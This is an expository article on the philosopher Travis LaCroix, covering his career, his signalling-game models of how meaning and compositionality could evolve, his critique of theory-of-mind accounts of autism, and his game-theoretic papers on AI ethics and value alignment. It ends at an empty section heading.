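# Travis LaCroix: from signalling games to AI value alignment

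## Education, posts and collaborators

Travis LaCroix is a Canadian philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and the evolution of language. He has been an assistant professor at Durham University in England since 2024. People in AI ethics mostly know him for his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025), in which he treats aligning AI with human values as a problem of delegating tasks. Before that he built mathematical models of how creatures without a language could come to share signals. Since 2022 he has also written on autism, challenging one of the best-known theories in psychology.

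Most of his formal work uses evolutionary game theory, which drops classical game theory's assumption that players are fully rational and anticipate one another's choices. The modeller starts with a population whose members follow different strategies and lets them interact. The more successful strategies then become more common, whether because individuals learn from experience, copy their neighbours or leave more offspring. Suppose slightly more than half of all drivers keep to the right. They have fewer collisions than the rest, so other drivers switch to the right, and the population ends up with a traffic rule that nobody imposed. LaCroix studies conventions of this kind, including the meanings of signals, which he also regards as conventions.

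On the AI side, the basic term is the objective function, which LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* as the mathematical specification of a system's goal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model step by step to improve its score on that function. A spam filter's function might count misclassified messages. Engineers can compute that count, but it may miss much of what people want from their email. For example, losing one job offer matters more than receiving ten advertisements.

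The value alignment problem, as usually stated, is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix thinks this statement is incomplete because it doesn't specify which values, or whose. When he writes about a system's own "values", he puts the word in quotation marks and means only the system's objective function, not anything mental.

### Training and posts

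LaCroix's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an associate degree in English from Camosun College in British Columbia (2011) and a BA from the University of British Columbia (2014) with honours in philosophy and English literature. He finished a master's at Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver, in 2016, and wrote his thesis on signalling games. In such a game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. The philosopher Nicolas Fillion chaired his committee, and the mathematician Matt DeVos was its external member.

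LaCroix took this further at the University of California, Irvine, where Brian Skyrms, who had shown how signalling conventions could arise through learning alone, belonged to the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science. Jeffrey Barrett supervised LaCroix's doctorate, and Skyrms, Simon Huttegger and Cailin O'Connor sat on the committee. LaCroix also earned a second master's degree, in social science, from Irvine's Institute for Mathematical Behavioral Sciences in March 2018, and worked as a teaching assistant in inductive logic, linguistics, language acquisition and statistics for economists. He received his PhD in March 2020. In his dissertation, he argued that the ability to use language to talk about language is a better clue to the origins of language than grammar.

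By then he had been working on AI for two years. In 2018, before finishing his thesis, he became a visiting researcher and research assistant at Mila, the artificial intelligence institute in Montréal, under Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. He pursued this work alongside his research on the evolution of language. He had a part in four talks scheduled for April to June 2020, all of which the organisers cancelled because of Covid-19. One was about language origins, one was about communication between learning agents whose interests conflict, and two presented a paper with Bengio on what machine learning and economics could learn from each other. Mila's profile page from his postdoctoral period also listed two concurrent research programmes, the evolution of language and the safety and ethics of AI.

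In 2020–21 he held two postdoctoral fellowships at once. One, in ethically aligned AI, was at Mila and the computer science department of the Université de Montréal, under Bengio and Dominic Martin of the Université du Québec à Montréal. The other, in social cognition, was at the University of Toronto under the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, split between the philosophy department and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. He turned down a further fellowship, in Calgary. During the same period he advised the Bank of Canada on AI ethics and data science.

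LaCroix went on to be assistant professor of ethics and computer science at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, from 2021 to 2024. He then moved to Durham University, which gave him tenure in September 2025. On his Durham staff page, *Dr Travis LaCroix*, he describes the philosophy and ethics of AI as his main research programme and also lists social dynamics and the philosophy of autism. He is still connected to Toronto as a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and since 2025 he has co-directed Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis, a project that surveys the profession. His two papers for a June 2026 conference in Montréal give Durham as his affiliation, and he was scheduled to lead the university's module on the ethics of AI and data science in 2026–27.

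### How teaching led to the book

In the summer of 2021, at the end of the Toronto fellowship, LaCroix taught a seminar in the philosophy of science called "Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem", later the title of his book. The need for the book seems to have come from a course on computing and society that he developed at Dalhousie, about the ways AI systems can diverge from human values. In a 2025 interview with Durham University, he said he had struggled to find a textbook for that course because the existing material was either too advanced or scattered across journals.

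In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, the philosopher of science Rune Nyrup (2026) says the book grew out of a compulsory course for computer science undergraduates. The course was probably Case Studies in Computing and Society, which LaCroix taught every winter from 2022 to 2024. He had between five and nine teaching assistants, which suggests the classes were large. In those winters he also taught a course on social, ethical and professional issues in computing. Nyrup, who teaches similar courses, credits the student audience with some of the book's virtues. LaCroix uses little jargon, and he ties the philosophy to a technically precise account of how neural networks work. Nyrup also finds a drawback in LaCroix's attempt to combine a textbook with the defence of an original thesis, because many chapters give the thesis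 only passing remarks between overviews.

LaCroix also tried out the material on professional audiences, at Stanford in January 2023 and later that year in a Canadian Philosophical Association symposium that he organised with Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Broadview Press published the 354-page book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2025), in the spring of 2025. Its contents follow his teaching, opening with a history of AI and a chapter on how present systems work before turning to the alignment problem in chapter 3. An appendix covers superintelligence, where many discussions of alignment begin.

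LaCroix also wrote or co-wrote the ethics chapter that ends *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), a technical textbook by the computer scientist Simon Prince. The chapter is about fifteen pages long and reaches readers who came for the mathematics. LaCroix lists himself as sole author in his curriculum vitae, but in *Research*, an annotated list of his work, he credits the chapter to himself and Prince.

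### Collaborators

Of the nine co-authors who matter most for his work on signalling, cooperation and AI, five are philosophers and four are computer scientists.

| Collaborator | Field | Joint work | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Barrett | Philosophy of science | *Epistemology and the Structure of Language* | 2020 |
| Cailin O'Connor | Philosophy of science | *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (also with Anders Geil); *Power by Association* | 2020; 2022 |
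| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | *Learning from Learning Machines* | 2019 (preprint) |
| Michael Noukhovitch | Machine learning | *Emergent Communication under Competition* (also with Angeliki Lazaridou and Aaron Courville) | 2021 |
| Aydin Mohseni | Philosophy of science | *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* | 2022 |
| Arianna Falbo | Philosophy | *Est-ce que vous compute?*, on AI and cultural code-switching | 2022 |
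| Simon Prince | Computer science | Ethics chapter in *Understanding Deep Learning* | 2023 |
| Sasha Luccioni | Computer science | *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics*; a paper on the language of AI, with Mallory | 2025; 2026 |
| Fintan Mallory | Philosophy of language | The same paper on the language of AI | 2026 |

The paper with Bengio has moved toward publication more slowly than the others. He and Bengio posted it in 2019, and it was still under review in April 2026.

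LaCroix's most recent collaboration returns to the philosophy of language. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the word "glosslighting" for a practice they find throughout the field, which is giving a familiar word a narrow technical sense while still benefiting from its ordinary one. For example, a company can say that its model "hallucinates" or "reasons", benefit from the suggestion that it has a mind, and fall back on the technical definition when a critic objects. Nobody has to intend the deception, as long as the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it. This makes the charge hard to rebut by pleading sincerity, but it also makes it very broad, since every science borrows ordinary words. The harmful cases should be those that systematically mislead some audiences, and showing this requires evidence in each case. The words they criticise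 include "agent" and "alignment", both of which LaCroix uses in his own definition of the alignment problem.

### The philosophy of autism

His third line of work, on the philosophy of autism, began with a graduate seminar at Dalhousie in the autumn of 2022. A Canadian research grant of about 75,000 dollars followed. He and two of his research assistants, Alexis Amero and Benjamin Sidloski, first surveyed the philosophical literature on autism. Their review, published in the journal *Synthese* in 2025, found the field underdeveloped and much of the writing uncritical, to the point of spreading stigmatising misinformation about autistic people.

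Since the 1980s many psychologists have explained autism as a deficit in "theory of mind", the ability to recognise that other people's beliefs and feelings may differ from one's own. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, LaCroix (2026) rejects both a strong version of this claim, that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and a weak version, that they often have difficulty with it. He gives the evidence in *Autistic people are not mind blind* (LaCroix, 2026). In the original 1985 experiment, a child had to predict where a doll would look for a marble that another doll had moved in her absence. One in five autistic children passed, which counts against the strong version. He argues against the weak version on the grounds that vocabulary often predicts performance on such tests better than autism does, and that scores on different tests do not correlate as they should if the tests all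 measured one ability. He adds that when autistic people passed a test, researchers made a harder one or stretched the definition of theory of mind. LaCroix calls this a "degenerating" research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for one that is revised to accommodate contrary evidence but yields no new predictions. He concludes that the programme is pseudoscience because scientists have not given it up.

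*Psychological Inquiry* printed the article with eight commentaries. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, who ran the 1985 experiment, wrote one of them with thirteen colleagues. *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?* (Baron-Cohen, Radecki, Allison and colleagues, 2026) makes a single point, that LaCroix ignores a very large number of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) which agree that autistic people have, on average, degrees of disability in theory of mind. This is a serious reply to the charge that the evidence is inconsistent. It doesn't support the strong version, since an average difference leaves room for many autistic people with no difficulty. It also doesn't settle the argument about the weak version. If the tests partly measure vocabulary, pooling them gives a more precise figure for a mixture of abilities, and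 the two sides would first have to agree on what the tests measure. LaCroix's word "pseudoscience" can also be challenged, because Lakatos himself allowed that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme for a time.

While some commentators were hostile, Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico (2026) found the case persuasive and asked why the theory has lasted, in *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?* They point to evidence that is compatible with several theories, to the structure of scientific networks, and to the convenience of standard tests. LaCroix addressed the same question in his published response. He has since extended the dispute to machines in a paper on theory of mind, AI and the politics of measurement, which he was due to present in Halifax in June 2026.

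## Signalling games and the origins of language

If people settled the meanings of their words by agreement, they must already have had a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of such an agreement in 1922 with a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" that meets to name the cow and the wolf. The philosopher David Lewis answered him in 1969 with the signalling game, and LaCroix's doctoral dissertation, *Complex Signals* (2020), starts from Lewis's answer.

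### How a signal gets its meaning

Lewis saw communication as a coordination problem. A speaker can use any word for a wolf, as long as hearers take it the same way. In the simplest game, nature picks a state at random, and each state has one act that suits it. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, which has no meaning at the outset. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. If the act suits the state, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get nothing.

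Write σ(m|s) for the probability that the sender sends signal m in state s, and ρ(a|m) for the probability that the receiver answers m with act a. If P(s) is the probability of state s, and a_s is the act that suits it, the expected payoff is

$$\pi(\sigma,\rho)=\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{m}\sigma(m\mid s)\,\rho(a_s\mid m)$$

Because every play pays 1 or 0, this number is also the players' success rate.

Lewis's players are rational, and they can coordinate through prior agreement, precedent or salience. Prior agreement does not help explain the first language. An option is salient if it stands out. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Similarly, an imitated growl might stand out as a signal for a predator. But this kind of salience works only if each player expects the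 other to notice it, and expects the other to expect this, which is a demanding assumption about creatures that cannot yet talk.

From 1996 onwards, Skyrms dropped the assumptions of rationality and salience and let the players learn by trial and error. In an example with three equally likely states, three signals (A, B and C) and three acts, the sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. On every play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it represents. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it represents. After a success, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. After a failure, they only put it back.

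At first they succeed a third of the time. Suppose that in state 1 the sender draws B and the receiver draws act 1. Two of the four balls in the sender's urn for state 1 now stand for B, and two of the four in the receiver's urn for B stand for act 1. Their chance of success in state 1 rises from 1/3 to 5/12. It drops slightly in the other two states, because the receiver is now more likely to respond to B with act 1, but the overall rate rises. After enough plays B may come to mean state 1, though neither player intended it to.

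Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that, with two equally likely states, this process leads the players to perfect signalling in the long run with probability 1, and that either of the two possible codes is equally likely to emerge. In Skyrms's simulations, which LaCroix cites, pairs succeeded about 80 per cent of the time after 100 plays and 90 per cent after 300.

### Partial pooling and the salience game

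With three states, the players can get stuck in a "partial-pooling" outcome, in which one signal covers two states and the other two signals both stand for the third. The table compares this outcome with a perfect signalling system.

| State | Perfect signalling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then act 1 | A, then act 1 |
| 2 | B, then act 2 | A, then act 1 (wrong) |
| 3 | C, then act 3 | B or C, then act 3 |
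| Success rate | 1 | 2/3 |

To escape partial pooling, both players would have to change at once. If only the sender changes, and uses C in state 2, the receiver takes it to mean state 3 and chooses the wrong act. If only the receiver changes, and responds to C with act 2, the pair fails whenever the sender uses C in state 3 and gains nothing in state 2, where the sender never uses C.

Barrett measured how often this happens in 1,000 simulated runs of a million plays each. He counted a run as a failure if its final success rate was below 80 per cent. About 10 per cent of runs failed with three states, 22 per cent with four and 59 per cent with eight. So Skyrms showed that meaning can arise without salience, but under this learning rule it does so less reliably as the number of states grows.

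LaCroix (2018), in *On Salience and Signaling in Sender-Receiver Games*, added a parameter for degrees of salience, which puts Lewis's and Skyrms's accounts at opposite ends of one scale. In his "salience game", no option stands out at first. An option that happens to succeed early becomes more salient, and the learning rule increases its advantage.

The rule resembles softmax, which weights each option by the exponential of its accumulated reward times a constant. Suppose the constant is 0.01 and one signal has earned 60 rewards and another 40. The urn rule picks the leader 60 per cent of the time and softmax 55 per cent. At 600 against 400, the urn rule still picks it 60 per cent of the time, but softmax picks it 88 per cent of the time. Players using softmax therefore explore more at first and commit later. LaCroix found that greater salience let populations avoid partial pooling and settle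 on a convention sooner.

Other changes to the learning rule also prevent partial pooling. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer proves that players who learn through a sequence of yes-or-no decisions reach perfect signalling in every game with equal numbers of states and signals, however likely each state is. Partial pooling therefore seems to be a weakness of simple urn learning that creatures without salience can avoid by learning differently.

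### The case against compositionality

Even perfect signalling of this kind is far from language. Most researchers place the difference in compositionality, the property by which the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who knows "red hat" and "blue cup" can understand "blue hat" on first hearing it. Explaining language, on this view, means explaining how compositional syntax evolved. LaCroix thinks this is the wrong place to start, and the argument of his dissertation runs as follows:

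1. Language evolved gradually out of simpler communication.
2. A communication system is either compositional or not, with nothing in between.
3. No known animal system contains a real precursor of compositionality.
4. Compositional syntax is therefore the wrong thing to explain first.

LaCroix directs his argument at his fellow gradualists, and in the dissertation he openly assumes the first premise without arguing for it. Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick, for example, can reject the argument because they hold that language appeared suddenly in *Homo sapiens*, within about the past 200,000 years.

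Many gradualists would reject the second premise. The linguists Ray Jackendoff and Ljiljana Progovac allow for intermediate stages between animal communication and full syntax. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, who works on the same kind of models as LaCroix, distinguishes "trivial" compositionality, where the meaning of a phrase is just the conjunction of its parts, from richer kinds. "Red hat" is trivially compositional because a red hat is red and is a hat, but "fake diamond" needs a richer kind because a fake diamond isn't a diamond. A population could plausibly have trivial compositionality long before it had the richer kinds.

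In *Less Is More*, a 2018 conference abstract, LaCroix himself proposed measuring the "degree of compositionality" by comparing the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of a complex signal with that of its parts. The measure was also meant to decide whether a signal is compositional at all, so he may have had in mind a scale with a threshold. That would save the premise but undermine the conclusion, because a trait that builds up in small steps and then crosses a threshold can be explained gradually. LaCroix even allows small jumps within gradualism.

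The evidence for the third premise comes from fieldwork. In *Summary of Dissertation*, LaCroix argues that animals that combine signals either do so only in minimal ways or evolved the ability separately from us, in which case it cannot be a precursor of ours. His main example in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2025) is the putty-nosed monkey, which has one alarm call for eagles and another for leopards. When a male gives both in sequence, the group moves to a new place. "Move on" has no obvious connection to eagles or leopards, so the monkeys are combining signals, but not compositionally.

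Other animals fit the premise less well. In 2016 Toshitaka Suzuki, David Wheatcroft and Michael Griesser reported that Japanese tits follow a call that makes others scan for danger with one that makes them approach. Birds that hear the calls in this order do both, but they rarely do so when experimenters reverse the order. LaCroix can reply that birds evolved this ability independently. That reply is harder to make for bonobos, which are among our closest relatives. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in April 2025 that wild bonobos combine calls in four compositional patterns, and that in three of these one call modifies the meaning of the other. LaCroix's paper, which the journal accepted in the same month, discusses neither species. He could still call the bonobo patterns minimal, since they are nowhere near the open-ended combinations of human language, but gradualists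 would expect a precursor in a close relative to be minimal.

### Reflexivity and modular composition

LaCroix would start instead with reflexivity, the ability to use language to talk about language. Animals lack this too, but he believes its precursors are easier to find and come in degrees. *Reflexivity, Functional Reference, and Modularity* (2021), which grew out of his dissertation defence, begins with functional reference. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and hearers respond to each call much as they would to the predator. If creatures with such signals came to use them about communication itself, they could influence how they communicated later. LaCroix expects that communication and cognition would then make each other more complex, with compositional syntax appearing as a by-product.

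In his "correction game", for example, players who have already learned signals for "yes" and "no" use them to help each other learn new signals.

Complexity grows through modular composition, in which one game takes the output of another as its input. LaCroix developed this mechanism from work by Barrett and Skyrms on how games could assemble themselves. Barrett's later *Self-Assembling Games and the Evolution of Salience* (2020) describes agents who learn by reinforcement which sources of information are worth attending to, and shows how this learning could join simple games into larger ones.

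In *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic*, LaCroix (2019) tests modular composition on the logical operation NAND ("not both"). NAND takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 only if both are 1. If the first input is 0, the output is always 1; if the first input is 1, the output is the opposite of the second. NAND thus combines two simpler operations on the second input, always outputting 1 and reversing the input, and the first input determines which one applies.

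In the model, sender A reports the first input and sender B the second. The receiver already knows the four possible one-input operations, but must learn which one to apply to B's signal for each signal from A. When the agents learn from scratch, the receiver has no such operations and must learn the right answer to each of the four possible pairs of signals separately. In a further version, the agents learn the parts and how to combine them at the same time, helped by an "executive" sender and receiver who decide which signals matter. LaCroix ran each version 1,000 times.

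| How the agents learn NAND | Runs above 95% success after 100,000 plays | Runs above 95% after 1,000,000 plays | Runs apparently stuck in pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 35% | 54% | 26% |
| Combining operations they already know | 47% | 66% | 8% |
| Learning parts and combination together | 64% | 88% | 4% |

LaCroix estimates that combining ready-made operations speeds up learning by an order of magnitude, because agents who did so performed roughly as well after 100,000 plays as agents learning from scratch did after a million. He concedes that learning from scratch is among the fastest methods over the first 10,000 plays, before pooling holds it back. The comparison also leaves out the time spent learning the simpler operations. This is a fairly minor omission, since agents who learned "always say 1" already averaged 92 per cent success over their first 100 plays, and those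 who learned "say the opposite" averaged 70 per cent.

The results for learning everything together depend more on simplifying assumptions. LaCroix dropped three of these one at a time, including the assumption that the receiver automatically knows the right output once it knows the inputs. After 100,000 plays, 43, 31 or 10 per cent of runs were above 95 per cent, depending on which assumption was dropped, compared with 35 per cent for learning from scratch. After a million plays, all three versions were again ahead of learning from scratch. So composition reliably keeps agents out of dead ends, but it doesn't always make them learn faster.

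It is also a stretch to call this talking about language. Sender A's signal indicates how the receiver should treat sender B's, which is very different from asking what a word means. LaCroix calls such abilities "proto-reflexive" and counts them as precursors, yet he refuses to count simple call combinations as "proto-compositional". A critic could fairly ask him to apply the same standard to both.

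### What the receiver understands

In his 2025 paper LaCroix has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on animals. In his example there are four states and two senders. Sender A signals whether the state is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and sender B signals whether it is odd or even. Together the two signals identify the state, so they look compositional. Then B replaces the signal for "odd" with a new sound. A listener who understood the parts would still learn from A whether the state is low or high. But the receiver in the standard model has a separate urn for every pair of signals, and the urn for the new pair still has its initial contents, so all four acts are equally likely. A's signal therefore gives the receiver no information, though it should still give one bit, enough to halve the possibilities.

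The signals are compositional only for the senders, since the receiver treats each pair as a single long word. LaCroix had complained in an earlier manuscript, *Accounting for Polysemy and Role Asymmetry in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, that such models ignore the difference between the two roles. Combining a few elements gives a speaker less to remember but doesn't help a listener who must learn every combination separately.

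LaCroix concludes that a new learning rule won't solve this and that the game itself needs a different structure. His preferred example is a 2020 model by Barrett, Skyrms and Calvin Cochran, which also has an executive sender and receiver. Compositional signalling does evolve there, and LaCroix attributes this to the executives, whose choices are about the signalling rather than the world.

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, agrees with LaCroix that receivers in the standard models never learn what the parts of a signal mean, but he offers a different solution by building receivers who do. One of them, the "minimalist", learns only from the individual signals, not from the pair as a whole. When one part changes or the receiver forgets it, the other part keeps its meaning, which is the test that LaCroix set. If this is right, compositional understanding depends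 on how the receiver learns, and reflexivity may not be needed to explain it. LaCroix could object that Freeborn has built attention to the parts into his receivers and still has to explain where it came from, though the same question applies to the executives in LaCroix's own favoured model.

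## From models of communication to questions about AI

By the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers were running signalling games with neural networks as sender and receiver. In this field, called emergent communication, they study how artificial agents develop signals when a task rewards them for it. Many measured success by whether the signals became compositional. At a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, LaCroix (2019) argued in *Biology and Compositionality* that compositionality was the wrong target.

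LaCroix took most of his case from his dissertation and added an argument about dates. Humans last shared an ancestor with the call-combining monkeys about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor had a precursor of compositional syntax, a few monkey species must have kept it unchanged for over 20 million years, the human line must have turned it into language within the last two million, and almost all the ancestor's other descendants must have lost it. LaCroix thinks this is possible but implausible. But he assumed that no great ape combines calls in this way, and the bonobo findings of 2025 count against that assumption.

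His example from machine learning was a network that had learned the commands "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" but failed on "jump twice". He suggested that networks fail such tests because researchers are pursuing the wrong goal. The failure doesn't show this, since the network's design or training data could equally be at fault. He could have found better support in the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), which covers several experiments where agents' codes extended to new combinations of meanings without being even weakly compositional. LaCroix recommended reflexivity instead of compositionality, but he had no neural-network experiment showing that it would work better. Today's language models handle "jump twice" easily, but they learned from human text, which is already compositional, so their success doesn't settle how compositionality could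 emerge.

In Lewis's signalling game the players succeed or fail together. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), which LaCroix wrote with Noukhovitch, Lazaridou and Courville, examines what happens when the players' interests partly conflict. The sender has a target point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away. The sender sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each player's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. The angle between the targets, or "bias", measures the conflict, from 0°, where the players have the same target, to 180°, where whatever one gains, the other loses.

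A receiver that ignores the message misses each target by 90° on average. At a bias of 120°, choosing the point halfway between the targets would miss each by only 60°, so both players could still gain from communicating. But a receiver that can work out where the targets are does best by choosing its own target, which misses the sender's by 120° and leaves the sender worse off than if it had sent nothing useful.

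Earlier researchers had reported only failures when competing agents learned by standard methods. The four found that communication did emerge under partial conflict, but decreased as the conflict grew and failed once the bias reached about 120°. They also separated communication from manipulation, in which the sender influences the receiver at the receiver's expense. A measure that records only whether messages change behaviour would not distinguish the two. The four also studied a negotiation game in which earlier agents had failed to communicate. They found that communication emerges there only if both sides benefit, and they got it to emerge by slightly changing the game. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), likewise expects meaningful communication between cooperating agents but not between fully competitive ones.

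### Companies as learning machines

In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) approached conflicting interests through economics. They compared a machine-learning system to a company, since each adapts its behaviour to maximise some quantity, such as reward or profit, which may conflict with society's interests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had argued in 2019 that a badly specified reward resembles an incomplete contract, because an engineer can't write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer can't specify what an employee should do in every circumstance. LaCroix and Bengio took up this early use of economics in AI safety and also asked what lawmakers and economists could learn from machine learning.

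Their first lesson is that an optimiser tends to go as far as its constraints allow, so any mistake in setting those constraints will matter. Suppose a factory earns 2 dollars per tonne and the law caps its output at 100 tonnes. Its profit, 2x, is highest at x = 100, exactly on the legal limit. More generally, when the objective and the constraints are all linear and the problem is bounded, some best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio concede that this isn't true of every problem. If the factory's profit were 2x − x²/80, it would stop at 80 tonnes and the cap would make no difference. They reply that large companies lobby to remove laws, which suggests that those laws do constrain the companies.

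LaCroix and Bengio mainly claim that implicit specifications work better than explicit rules for anything as complex as moral conduct. Deep networks outperform rule-based AI at recognising images and translating text, and nobody could rewrite what these networks compute as a short list of rules. By analogy, LaCroix and Bengio argue that the law should rely more on general principles and human judgement. They point out that a Canadian driver stopped at 115 km/h in a 100 km/h zone may accept the penalty, while one stopped at 102 may feel wronged, because drivers understand the purpose of the limit as well as its wording. They suggest giving civil servants more discretion, and taxing or rewarding companies according to audits of their effect on society.

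LaCroix and Bengio's analogy is weakest where their argument most depends on it. In deep learning, the function that the network ends up computing is implicit, but the training objective is an exact formula, and networks exploit its gaps much as companies exploit loopholes. Translation networks also learn from huge numbers of examples with known answers, and no regulator can supply such examples for moral conduct. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that precise rules make officials more consistent and harder to corrupt, and they don't propose abolishing such rules.

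### The tragedy of the AI commons

Most rules for AI research at the time were voluntary. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues counted 84 sets of ethics principles, 88 per cent of them released since 2016. An earlier study had found that such codes hardly affect what technology professionals do. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) explain this weak effect as a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each has a reason not to. A lab that follows a guideline may have to run extra checks or turn down a lucrative weapons contract. It can avoid the expense by ignoring the guideline and still benefit from other labs' restraint.

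Their model, which the journal *Synthese* published in 2022, has a population of 100 researchers divided into groups of N, such as laboratories. Each researcher starts with an endowment b. Cooperators follow the guideline and give up a fraction c of their endowment, while defectors pay nothing. A group succeeds if it has at least n* cooperators, where n* is a threshold share p* of the group, rounded up. If it falls short, then with probability r everyone in it loses a fraction m of their endowment. Both r and m stand for what people believe about the danger, which may be wrong. With n_C cooperators in the group, the payoffs are

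$$\pi_C(n_C)=b\,\Theta+b(1-rm)(1-\Theta)-cb$$

$$\pi_D(n_C)=\pi_C(n_C)+cb$$

where Θ is 1 if the group succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In a group of five with a threshold of one half, three members must cooperate for the group to succeed. The table gives one member's payoff, depending on what the other four do, when b is 1, the product rm is 0.5 and the cost c is 0.1.

| Other members who cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
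|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Defecting pays slightly better in every case but one. When exactly two others cooperate, the member's own choice decides whether the group succeeds, and cooperating pays much better. If each of the others cooperates with probability x, this happens with probability 6x²(1 − x)², so the expected gain from cooperating is

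$$0.5\times 6x^2(1-x)^2-0.1$$

This is positive when x lies between about 24 and 76 per cent. Below 24 per cent, cooperation dies out. Above 76 per cent, members can rely on the others, and defection spreads until the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In a group of 20 with the same threshold share, one member's choice is decisive at most 18 per cent of the time. The expected benefit is then at most about 0.09, less than the cost of 0.1, so defection has the higher expected payoff whatever the others' average rate of cooperation.

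Strategies spread by imitation. The model picks two people at random, and the first copies the second with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{other}})}}$$

LaCroix and Mohseni set λ, the strength of selection, at 5. At this setting, a person copies another's strategy 62 per cent of the time if it earns 0.1 more than their own, and 38 per cent of the time if it earns 0.1 less. People therefore sometimes adopt the worse strategy, and the model also adds some random experimentation. This noise can move a population from one stable state to another, so they also calculate how much time the population spends near each. Even where a mixture with many cooperators is stable, the population may spend most of its time near universal defection.

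They prove that selection favours cooperation more as it demands less of cooperators, as groups get smaller, and as the perceived risk and severity of failure rise. They therefore recommend undemanding commitments, small and decentralised groups, voluntary membership (so that willing cooperators can find one another), accurate information about risks, and single policies rather than long packages. They add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, but the model doesn't include the possibility that people who discover the exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

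The model also leaves out rewards, punishments and social networks, gives everyone the same resources, and assumes that those who promise to cooperate do so. LaCroix and Mohseni mention most of these gaps and offer the results as hypotheses to test. The assumption about promises matters in their example, a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They count ratification as cooperation, but a government can vote for a text and then do little about it. UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation in November 2021.

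A more serious gap is that, in the model, a group's failure harms only its own members. This is largely why small groups do so well, since someone in a group of one suffers all the harm from defecting. When a laboratory releases a harmful system, much of the damage falls on outsiders. A small laboratory then has little more reason to cooperate than a large one, which makes the case for small groups much weaker.

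### Power and social identity

The researchers in that model are interchangeable, but *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022) models people who differ in power and belong to one of two visible groups. Pairs divide a resource worth 10, and each person demands a low, medium or high share. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise each gets a fallback payoff, and LaCroix and O'Connor treat a person with a better fallback as more powerful. Each person remembers how recent opponents behaved and chooses the demand that would have done best against them.

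Suppose the demands are 4, 5 and 6, and a player has met only low and medium demands from the other group. A player with a fallback of 0 will ask for 6 only if more than five-sixths of those opponents demanded 4. A player with a fallback of 3 will do so if more than two-thirds did. The secure player therefore makes high demands sooner. The other group learns to expect them and asks for less, and the rest of the secure player's group learns that high demands work. LaCroix and O'Connor found that even one powerful member makes it more likely that the whole group gets the larger share. A powerful person in the other group can still get less. They compare this with women who earn at least as much as their husbands but still do more of the housework.

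When Nautilus asked O'Connor whether game-theory models of inequity hold in the real world, she answered "maybe". The models show that inequity can arise very easily, but not how much real inequity arises this way.

LaCroix's 2022 paper with Falbo is about social identity in communication. Cultural code-switching means changing how one speaks, behaves or looks to suit a social setting. An AI system that ignores this may lead people to hide part of who they are, for example if job applicants drop their dialect because they expect hiring software to misread it. As LaCroix summarises the argument, this "cultural smothering" is a form of self-silencing that can widen existing inequalities. The concept builds on the philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of testimonial smothering, in which speakers hold back what they know because their audience seems unable to take it in. In Lewis's game both players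 lose equally from a misunderstanding, whereas here the less powerful side does most of the adapting.

### Does alignment require language?

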